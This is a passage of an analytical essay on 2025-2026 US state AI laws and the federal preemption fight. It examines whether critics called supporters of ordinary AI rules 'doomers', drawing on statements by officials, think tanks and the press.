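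Polis signed the new bill on May 14, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although xAI's suit was still pending when he signed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that regretted the change, lists what legislators took out:

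- the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination
- the risk-management programs
- the impact assessments
- the reports to the attorney general

Under the replacement, the Denver warehouse still has to tell applicants that it uses the software. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new law confirms that both companies can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, but it doesn't create a separate duty to prevent discrimination. It divides liability between them according to fault and voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

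### The practical objections

Many of the objections to the 2024 law were about cost and workability. Polis wrote that it would "create a complex compliance regime" and that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He also worried that a patchwork of state laws would deter competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him to veto the bill, saying legislators had rushed it through without working out where existing law fell short. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* predicted that small developers would struggle with "mountains of new red tape".

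The law's vagueness bothered both companies and civil-society groups. According to Rice and colleagues, companies told legislators that a developer is badly placed to discover discrimination by its customers and that it can be hard to tell one biased decision from an illegal pattern. Civil-society groups worried that, because the law let each company choose how to test for bias, a company could pick a lenient test and declare itself unbiased.

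Cost estimates varied widely. Longe (2025), in *Colorado's AI Catastrophe*, put Colorado's administrative costs at $5 million a year and said similar rules would cost Florida's economy $38 billion. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, cited a forecast of more than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output in Colorado's technology sector. The Florida figure came from Longe's think tank, the James Madison Institute, which opposes such laws, and it is weak evidence of the costs in Colorado.

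Someone could make any of these objections and still think that biased hiring software is a serious problem. Several critics argued that existing discrimination law was the right way to address it. Longe suggested "a modest amendment" to make clear that such laws cover AI, which is close to what Colorado did nine months later.

### "Woke", "DEI" and "alarmists"

Other criticism was about the politics or motives behind the law. Much of it referred to DEI, short for diversity, equity and inclusion, which conservatives often use as shorthand for racial and gender preferences:

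- David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said on the *All-In* podcast that the law meant "woke AI again" and that this was its whole point, MeriTalk reported. In a television interview covered by Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he objected to Democratic states trying to insert "their woke ideology" into AI models.
- Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.
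- Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, wrote that the law would essentially require "a DEI oversight layer". They accused Democrats of wanting to turn AI into a "boogeyman".
- Edward Longe called the law's supporters "AI alarmists" and accused them of "virtue signaling about algorithmic fairness".
- Jon Caldara, president of the Independence Institute in Denver, wrote in Caldara, in *Gov. Jared Polis loves AI to death*, that the law was the work of the "we see oppression even before it exists" crowd.

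Sacks gave the fullest argument for the DEI charge. He said the only way he could see for developers to comply was to build a "DEI layer" into their models to prevent outputs with a disparate impact. In the warehouse example, he might be right if a developer noticed the difference between men and women and added points to every woman's score. The software would then treat two otherwise identical applications differently because of sex, which is what the Justice Department said the law forced companies to do.

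But the developer could also drop the penalty for gaps in employment. If those gaps don't predict how well people do the job, dropping it makes the software fairer to women without making it less accurate, and doesn't require data on anyone's sex. The decision is harder when a penalty is for something that does predict performance, because removing it would make the software less accurate. The law required "reasonable care" in such cases but didn't specify how much accuracy a company had to give up.

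Sacks also made the law sound harsher than it was. On television he said that an AI model's disparate impact was simply illegal in Colorado, and asked how developers could know all the ways customers would use their models. Rice and colleagues thought the law probably did not make companies liable for every disparity, because it required only reasonable care. The developer's duty of care also covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. Sacks was right, though, that the law reached beyond intentional discrimination, a concern Polis had also raised.

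The political objections continued after the repeal, even though Colorado had removed much of the paperwork that business groups complained about. In July 2026, Arnold & Porter reported, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about AI accuracy that cited the original law as an example of states making companies build "ideological bias" into their models. The FTC acknowledged Colorado's changes but said the new version raised many of the same concerns. It objected in particular to the liability rules, which it thought would pressure developers to alter their models' outputs.

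None of the attacks quoted here contains the word "doomer". They are only a selection, and critics may well have used the word in hearings, on social media or in other articles. But the selection includes a Justice Department announcement and interviews with the White House's AI adviser, where the word would have mattered most. Sacks's choice of "woke" is especially informative because he readily used "doomer" against other targets in the same year.

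"Woke" is an objection to the values a law would impose, so Sacks could make it even if Rodriguez had never worried about extinction. Longe's term "AI alarmists" is much closer to "doomer". Longe wrote that existing laws already address "the very harms AI alarmists claim to fear", referring to discriminatory decisions about things like jobs and loans. If Longe had written "doomers" instead of "alarmists", the sentence would be a clear example of the extended sense. Caldara similarly accused the law's supporters of seeing dangers that don't exist. So at least two think tanks accused supporters of an ordinary AI rule of needless fear, but without using the word "doomer".

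### Similar bills in other states

Colorado's law closely followed a Connecticut bill, and legislators in Virginia and Texas also took up AI bills. Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill in March 2025, calling it "burdensome". According to Arnold & Porter, Texas legislators softened their bill so that a claim of discrimination requires intent, not disparate impact alone. Polis had wanted the same change in Colorado.

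"Burdensome" is a practical objection, but one governor's explanation of one veto is very weak evidence of how opponents talked in three legislatures. Some opponents may have called the bills' sponsors doomers.

### Did critics see one movement?

Critics could come to use "doomer" and "woke" interchangeably if they believed that AI-safety advocates and anti-discrimination advocates belonged to one movement. None of the critics of Colorado's law quoted above makes that claim outright, though some come close.

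On *All-In*, Sacks blamed a "regulatory frenzy" in the states and discussed Colorado's law together with SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report on safety and on the greatest risks their technology poses. He objected to the content of Colorado's law. According to MeriTalk, he said SB 53 was not bad by itself, but he worried that startups would have to comply with 50 different sets of reporting rules. He also said Republican states were joining in, with lighter proposals, because everyone felt they had to do something about AI. That sounds more like a complaint about political fashion than about an organized movement.

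In the Fox Business interview, he connected state regulation with fear more directly. He said state politicians were exploiting anxiety about AI, and that "horror stories" without data behind them were shaping new rules. He was criticizing state AI bills in general, but he had just attacked Colorado's, so a viewer could reasonably have concluded that fear was behind the discrimination law too. Frazier and Thierer made a similar connection in print. They called the Biden administration's approach to AI a "fear-based blueprint", said Democratic states wanted to revive it, and gave Colorado's law as their first example. They associate both fear and DEI with the Democratic Party, and do not mention extinction or the AI-safety movement.

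The advocates did not always feel like allies. Merve Hickok, for example, complained that money was polarizing the field. But their proposals can end up in the same bill. In 2026 Connecticut passed an act that stops employers from using automated decision-making as a defense against discrimination claims. The act also protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models, a measure that people worried about catastrophe often support. If an opponent called the act's sponsors doomers without saying why, it would be hard to tell which of the two measures the opponent objected to.

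## Transparency and child-safety rules

In 2026 Utah legislators considered HB 286, which, like Connecticut's act, addressed both catastrophe and more ordinary harms. It would have made the largest AI companies publish plans for preventing mass-casualty disasters and for protecting children. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died without a final vote. Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" failed the same spring, although it dealt with chatbots and parental consent and had no rules about catastrophe. Either debate could have prompted people to use the word "doomer".

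### Three kinds of transparency rule

Politicians use "transparency" for at least three different demands on AI companies:

- **Telling people they are talking to a machine.** Utah began requiring this in 2024, in what UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound).
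- **Disclosing training data.** The California law that xAI sued to overturn is an example.
- **Publishing safety plans for the most capable models.** California's SB 53 is one such law, and New York's RAISE Act is another.

Rules on chatbots identifying themselves and on training data address ordinary problems such as deception and copyright. Only the safety plans concern catastrophe, so their backers are the most likely to be doomers in the original sense.

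Supporters of the Utah AI bill may not be "doomers." The bill set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a legislator could vote for it while worrying about nothing worse than a cyberattack on a power grid.

### What HB 286 required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced the Utah bill in January 2026. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) was mainly about "large frontier developers", companies that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. It did not require them to disclose training data or to tell users they were talking to a machine.

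It defined two types of risk. A catastrophic risk was a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to a disaster above the threshold in one of three ways:

- by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

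A child safety risk was the risk that a chatbot would behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Such behavior included encouraging self-harm.

| | Duties about catastrophe | Duties about children |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | Publish and follow a public safety plan, including security against theft of the model | Publish and follow a child protection plan |
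| **Before release** | Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model used in a covered chatbot |
| **Extra reports** | Tell the authorities within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent danger to life; normally report every three months on models used inside the company | None |

Other duties applied to both risks. Developers could not make materially false statements about either one, and large developers had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days. Employees who reported dangers facing the public or a minor were protected from retaliation. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

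The bill let companies choose their own safety measures but required them to follow their plans. Fiefia told a House committee on January 27 that he had already removed mandatory outside audits. He called the child protection plan the more restrictive part because other states didn't require one, as Cabrera reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026).

### How the Utah bill stalled

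Fiefia opened that hearing with the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. The committee voted unanimously for the bill. TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed it. Its regional director, Andrew Wood, said the bill was "overly prescriptive" and that it "improperly conflates" child safety with "highly technical frontier model safety requirements".

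Before the hearing, Kirk Cullimore, the Utah Senate majority leader and sponsor of most of the state's earlier AI laws, worried that HB 286 would influence how companies build models. He wanted a "super light touch" on development, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children*. Kevin Frazier, who had also attacked Colorado's law, told the same reporter that legislators should not design rules around "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users. He was talking about both HB 286 and a separate chatbot bill from Fiefia, and thought they blamed AI for much deeper mental health problems among young people.

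On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent state leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It says the office is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considers it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and suggests no amendments. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story, cited a source who said White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. One official had told him that nothing he could do would make the official happy.

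The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then "circled" the bill, setting it aside on the House floor, and it never got a final vote. House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that it "went well beyond protecting kids" and strayed into "troubling" regulatory territory. He had also said he understood the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", as Cabrera reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

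The same leaders supported Fiefia's chatbot bill. It would require companion chatbots, which imitate friends or romantic partners, to remind minors every hour that the chatbot isn't human. It would also ban chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. By the last week of the session, the bill had passed the House and cleared a Senate committee. Utah's leaders were therefore willing to work with Fiefia to regulate AI for the protection of children. They said they objected to HB 286 because it regulated the development of powerful models.

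The bill's supporters blamed David Sacks, although the memo doesn't mention him. Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling him to stay away. A White House official replied that the administration "fully supports child safety" and had never told a state it could not protect children, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026).

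Melissa McKay, the center's policy director, thought the memo had doomed the bill. She is probably right about the House, where the bill had been doing well, but Cullimore had early doubts, so it might have had trouble in the Senate anyway. The fight did Fiefia no obvious harm. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that he had campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate.

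### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Governor Ron DeSantis's bill was a collection of ordinary AI rules. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) lists its main provisions. The bill barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and required them to remind users that they were not human. Parents could opt their children out of AI tools at school. Companies had 45 days to correct most violations before facing fines of up to $50,000. The bill also restricted the unauthorized use of people's names and likenesses and barred state offices from using AI tools made in China.

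According to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025), DeSantis promoted the bill alongside Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot. DeSantis's language was often apocalyptic, and an opponent could have cited it to call him a doomer. He warned of "an age of darkness and deceit", and the Senate sponsor, Tom Leek, spoke of an "inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain relationships that users believe are real.

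The Florida Senate passed the bill in early March 2026, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it to a vote. He said the federal government had "first dibs" on AI and that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech". The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. A source close to the House leadership said Perez was already against it.

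DeSantis tried again in a special session, and the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on April 28. Perez again declined to take it up, this time saying that no House member had filed a version. Mitchell (2026) noted in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Perez the week before.

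Opponents outside government mostly called the bill too broad. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) said its definition of AI could cover weather apps. The alliance also argued that parental consent would require a "show-your-papers system", because a chatbot company would have to check everyone's age. Tom Mann of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the bill risked "significant compliance burdens" and raised concerns about privacy and free expression. The privacy objection is serious because a company cannot tell which users need a parent's permission without learning something about their ages.

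In *Governor DeSantis Should Champion AI Innovation*, Jamison (2025) accused Florida of drifting toward the "regulatory reflexes" of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. Jamison thought DeSantis was "right to be concerned" but wanted the state to police misuse of AI instead of regulating the technology. This criticism is mild and nearly the opposite of calling someone a doomer.

The White House's contact with Perez shows that it also objected to rules unrelated to catastrophe. An administration official told The Daily Signal that the White House science office opposed state AI laws because it believed they harmed technology companies. That reason would apply equally to a safety plan for a frontier model and a parental-consent rule. But another official said the White House supported regulation to protect minors and pointed to the December 2025 executive order, which promised to spare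 child-safety laws.

### "The Left", "fear" and effective altruism

None of these officials or trade groups used "doomer", "effective altruist" or "safetyist" in their statements on the two bills. The omission is more informative in Utah, because HB 286 had a section on catastrophic risks and some of its backers were worried about AI escaping human control. They could defensibly have been called doomers, and Sacks had complained about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" three months before the memo. But the memo is too short to show what its writer thought of Fiefia, and the White House's conversations with him and with Perez's staff were private.

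Some critics accused supporters of being too fearful. Frazier referred to "speculative fears," and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance complained that "fear, political opportunism, and persistent falsehoods" were driving AI policy. Both were attacking rules to protect children or consumers, so their words, like Longe's phrase "AI alarmists" in the Colorado debate, come close to the extended sense of "doomer" without using the word.

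The conservative press went further, and its main targets were outside groups. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* repeatedly invoked effective altruism, applying the term to two nonprofits that supported HB 286 (Encode AI and the Secure AI Project), to their donors, and to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had testified for the bill and had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2017. The article called the bill "nearly a carbon copy of California-style hyper regulatory activism". It described Fiefia as a freshman whom the network had "recruited", which makes Fiefia sound more like a dupe than a believer.

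The headline of *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, another article in the newsletter The Dossier, accused "AI Doomsayers" of building a fake grassroots movement. The target was Humans First, a national campaign that The Dossier said two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated. That center organized the 2023 statement on extinction, so "doomsayers" was fairly close to the original sense of "doomer".

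Other conservative writers described the same people without these labels. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* covered many of the same lobbyists and donors as The Dossier but called them "liberal" and "left-of-center". To readers in a state with a Republican supermajority, that was probably more damaging than being accused of believing in an AI catastrophe. Blaze Media's *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations* criticized Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's "hostility toward artificial intelligence".

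The conservative press was divided over the Utah bill. The Examiner also ran an opinion piece in its favor. A Deseret News op-ed cited polling by the conservative Institute for Family Studies and defended the bill by pointing to the deaths of teenagers and the danger of a superintelligence beyond human control. Critics could easily have called its writers "doomers", although the op-ed also discussed at length the duty to protect families.

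### Was child safety a vehicle?

The Dossier's main accusation was that activists used children to "smuggle" AI regulation into Republican states. It called the child-safety framing of HB 286 "mere window dressing" for rules about frontier models. If that is right, some campaigners who appear to want ordinary AI rules are really seeking catastrophic-risk laws, and opponents have some excuse for treating supporters of either as one group.

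There is good evidence that groups worried about catastrophe helped create and promote the bill. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on January 14, five days before he unveiled the bill. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, told the Examiner that in Utah the group had worked with policymakers, organizations and bereaved parents "to help craft smart policy". Encode and the Secure AI Project commissioned a favorable poll, which Encode then used in a mass-texting campaign. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map.

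The two groups also worked together in other states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that they had hired lobbyists in Nebraska and Tennessee before Republicans there introduced bills requiring similar safety plans. The groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March.

The drafting of HB 286 gives the accusation some further support. Its child-safety duties covered only chatbots run by large frontier developers and used by at least a million people a month. A small company with a companion chatbot popular among teenagers would have had no duties. Someone writing a bill purely to protect children would be unlikely to start with the amount of computing power used to train a model. Supporters nevertheless put children first in their publicity. The headline of MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to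 Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* doesn't mention the catastrophic-risk duties.

But the sponsor announced the catastrophic-risk provisions openly, so "smuggle" is the wrong word. The launch statement in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* begins by saying the bill would guard against "the most severe risks" from advanced AI. It credits both AI experts and child safety groups with extensive input, though it doesn't specify who wrote which clause. In the bill, the section on catastrophic risks comes before the one on children and has "catastrophic" in its title, so any legislator who read the bill would have seen it.

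The child-safety duties were also substantive. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a sympathetic account, identifies them as the main way HB 286 went beyond California's SB 53. They gave TechNet another reason to oppose the bill. If Fiefia had cared only about catastrophe, he could have copied SB 53 and avoided that objection, although he might then have had trouble interesting Utah's parents in the bill.

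The donation is weak evidence that Encode bought the bill. A Secure AI Project analyst had registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, so the campaign had probably started well before January. Fiefia had also become known for an online privacy law the previous year. The simplest explanation is that Encode gave money to a politician who already agreed with it.

The Dossier's account of Encode's funding is also doubtful. It traces the money through the Future of Life Institute to Dustin Moskovitz. The Examiner, using tax filings and statements by Encode's founder, found support from the Heising-Simons Foundation and from organizations linked to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. These are not the donors one would expect if Encode were simply a front for effective altruists, though it may also have received money from the institute.

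Encode's *Our values and priorities* openly lists preventing "AI-enabled catastrophe" and keeping children safe online as separate goals. The wider movement also has both concerns. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, another nonprofit, described "two big buckets" of worries, immediate harms and existential threats. People can sincerely hold both, and a campaigner who does will naturally emphasize whichever appeals more to the audience.

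Many of the bill's other supporters had different reasons for backing it. About a dozen child-safety organizations wrote to Utah's leaders in its favor, as did a group of bereaved parents, some of whom blamed social media for their children's deaths and had been campaigning for years. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about suicide, had since pressed legislators to regulate technology companies. Calling DeSerio a doomer for supporting HB 286 would, at best, be applying the word by association.

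The accusation hardly applies to Florida. The Dossier listed the state among those with "parallel legislation", but DeSantis's bill did not require safety plans for frontier models, so its child-safety rules could not have disguised such a requirement. Tampa Free Press' *Humanity vs. The Machine* reports that Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, joined a panel promoting the governor's proposal. This was the one visible link to people who fear catastrophe. A critic could have used Tegmark's appearance to call the bill a doomer project, but Perez, the trade association and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance all argued against the bill on other grounds.

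## The fight over preempting state AI laws

The White House pressured Utah and Florida over particular bills, and it also wanted Congress to override most state AI laws at once. The threat of such a law brought together supporters of hiring rules, chatbot rules and frontier-model rules, and gave other people a reason to want a single name for them. By December 2025, two Washington reporters were calling one side of the argument "AI doomers", although that side's main demands were AI regulation and tighter limits on chip exports.

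### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025, a House committee added a moratorium to that year's budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported the idea, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

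The idea came back in November, when President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state ones (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. He gave up after a large bipartisan coalition formed to stop him, according to the Punchbowl News technology newsletter *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026* (Areas Munhoz and Brody, 2025).

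Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the executive order he signed on December 11 relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband program.
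- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress. Their draft could not touch state laws on child safety or a state's own use of AI, and it had to leave most rules on data center infrastructure alone.

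Trump gave three reasons for the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that fifty sets of rules would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that laws like Colorado's would put "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some states were regulating business outside their borders. He did not use the word "doomer" in the order or accuse the states of panicking about AI.

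This is mildly surprising, because the order gave the special adviser for AI and crypto, David Sacks, a role in nearly every step. Sacks had attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" the month before. Lawyers write executive orders in formal language, so the omission is weak evidence of how officials talked in private. But it does show that the administration could make its whole public case for preemption without mentioning extinction or the people who worry about it.

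### Narrower proposals

In March 2026 the White House published its legislative recommendations for Congress, which covered less than the moratorium had. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to override state laws on AI development but keep many that protect children and consumers. The administration argued that developing AI is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

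Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers were "on edge" about it. The two representatives introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

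| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| **House moratorium, 2025** | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | General laws, such as those on discrimination and negligence |
| **White House framework, March 2026** | Laws that regulate AI development, restrict the use of AI for otherwise legal activities, or punish developers for other people's crimes | General laws, including ones that protect children and consumers; zoning; a state's own use of AI |
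| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | New duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for businesses and people who use AI; protections for minors; state purchasing |

The change in scope affected who had the most to lose. Under the 2025 moratorium, a nurses' union that wanted limits on hospital algorithms had as much at stake as a group that feared runaway AI. The FRONTIER Act mainly affects state laws resembling California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophe. Someone could therefore reasonably call an opponent of the FRONTIER Act a doomer in the original sense, while applying the word to an opponent of the 2025 moratorium would have needed much more explanation.

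At the end of November 2026, Congress still had not passed a preemption law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the House from January and that Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones. For example, a state could still give developers three days to report a dangerous incident if federal law gave them 15. A federal ceiling would override the state's deadline. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any such bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the regulation many new members want "heavy-handed", a criticism unrelated to doom.

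### Who opposed preemption

The best evidence about the opponents comes from letters they signed. On May 19, 2025, 141 organizations asked Congress to reject the moratorium. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists teachers' and nurses' unions, Greenpeace USA, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Innocence Project, the American Federation of Musicians and Dance/USA among the signers.

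At most two of the letter's 141 signatories work mainly on catastrophic risk: Encode, which helped promote Utah's HB 286, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Both also work on other subjects, so the number may be lower. The Distributed AI Research Institute also signed. Its founder, Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known opponents of extinction forecasts, so calling every signatory a doomer would apply the label to her institute too.

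The signers wrote about hiring, housing, health care and policing, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors, and about fake pornography of women and girls. They worried that states could not enforce even general discrimination law without the power to find out how a company's software worked. Near the end they mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They did not mention human extinction or AI escaping control.

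Signing a letter takes little effort, and a small choir association counts for as much as a group with a team of lobbyists. Consumer advocates organized this letter and presumably asked their usual allies first. The count of two organizations out of 141 therefore doesn't show what share of the money or lobbying came from people who fear catastrophe, but it does rule out the idea that such people made up most of the coalition.

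People with that fear were easier to find among the ten organizations and seven individuals who signed a December 2025 letter about whistleblowers. The letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both of whom have warned that AI could cause human extinction. The signers argued that a worker can't report a violation of a law that no longer exists. They began with harm to children, including the death of Adam Raine, and with transparency about automated decisions in jobs and housing. They then defended SB 53 because it protects employees who report catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, even if their company has broken no law.

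The original sense of "doomer" fits some of the individuals who signed that letter, but it fits the organizations less well. The Government Accountability Project and the Anti-Fraud Coalition, for instance, would want to protect whistleblowers in any industry.

In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, and 13 other organizations wrote to several Democrats in Congress, asking them to reject an endorsement from Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted preemption. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) describes the other signers as groups concerned with children's online safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety. The signers argued that preemption would cancel state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products, stop companies from using surveillance to set prices, and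 protect workers. Much of the letter was about the super PAC's ties to Trump, which is an appeal to Democrats and little evidence of the signers' views on AI.

Republicans had their own objections. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene defending the right of states to regulate "AI and anything else". Her argument would apply equally to federal law on any other subject. Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, told Weigel that the president needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement.

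### "AI boomers" and "AI doomers"

Areas Munhoz and Brody called the coming midterm campaign "a battle between the AI boomers and the AI doomers" in the same December 2025 newsletter that described Scalise's defeat. They began their accounts of the two camps with the words "Boomers" and "Doomers".

The "boomers" in this fight, as opposed to the "doomers", were the super PACs of Leading the Future. Its donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir. The group was ready to spend $100 million, mainly to help candidates who would let the federal government block state AI rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

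The groups they called doomers were two super PACs that Carson was launching with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Carson and Stewart hoped to raise $50 million. Their two main issues were AI regulation and controls on exports of AI chips to China, and Carson strongly opposed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips there. The PACs would support candidates from either party who thought that government should regulate AI and that states should have a role, especially while there was no federal law.

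Areas Munhoz and Brody did not report that Carson or Stewart expected a catastrophe. They also called this camp "AI skeptics", but reported that Carson and his allies did not consider themselves against AI. Carson said the same of most people, "They're not opposed to it, they're anxious." He thought AI needed more guardrails to flourish, and that the public would turn against it if companies lost people's trust.

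The two reporters call this camp "doomers" in their own words, which is a clear example of the extended sense. If Carson had told them that AI had no chance of causing human extinction, they could have added that and left the rest of the article unchanged. They were not using "doomer" by association either, since Carson had not yet disclosed his donors and the article doesn't mention effective altruism.

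Americans for Responsible Innovation does, however, work on the dangers of the most advanced models. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, for example, the group welcomed it as an improvement but complained that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). A well-informed reader of Punchbowl might have taken "doomers" to refer to this kind of work, but that would not explain why chip exports came under the heading. Many people want to keep advanced chips from China because they worry about its army, a concern that does not depend on expecting AI to become uncontrollable.

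### Fortune's "doomer mindset"

In January 2026 Sacks appeared at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. Bove wrote in Fortune's report on the conversation that, according to Sacks, the "so-called AI doomer mindset" was a "self-inflicted injury". This wording could easily give the impression that Sacks had complained about doomers.

The phrase "doomer mindset" is Bove's, however. In the remarks Bove attributes to him, Sacks said that people in Western countries were less optimistic about AI and that he feared a "fit of pessimism". Bove connected that fear to overregulation and to Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers. Sacks had used "doomer" before, so he may have said it in a part of the conversation that Bove did not quote, but the article is not evidence that he applied it to supporters of state AI laws.

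Bove defined the doomer mindset as the view that "unconstrained AI will eventually amount to a net negative for humanity", perhaps even causing society to collapse. This definition is good evidence of what a business reporter thought "doomer" meant. Collapse is close to the original sense, but "net negative" covers far more. Someone who believed that unregulated AI would make most people poorer and lonelier, without killing anyone, would have the doomer mindset by this definition.

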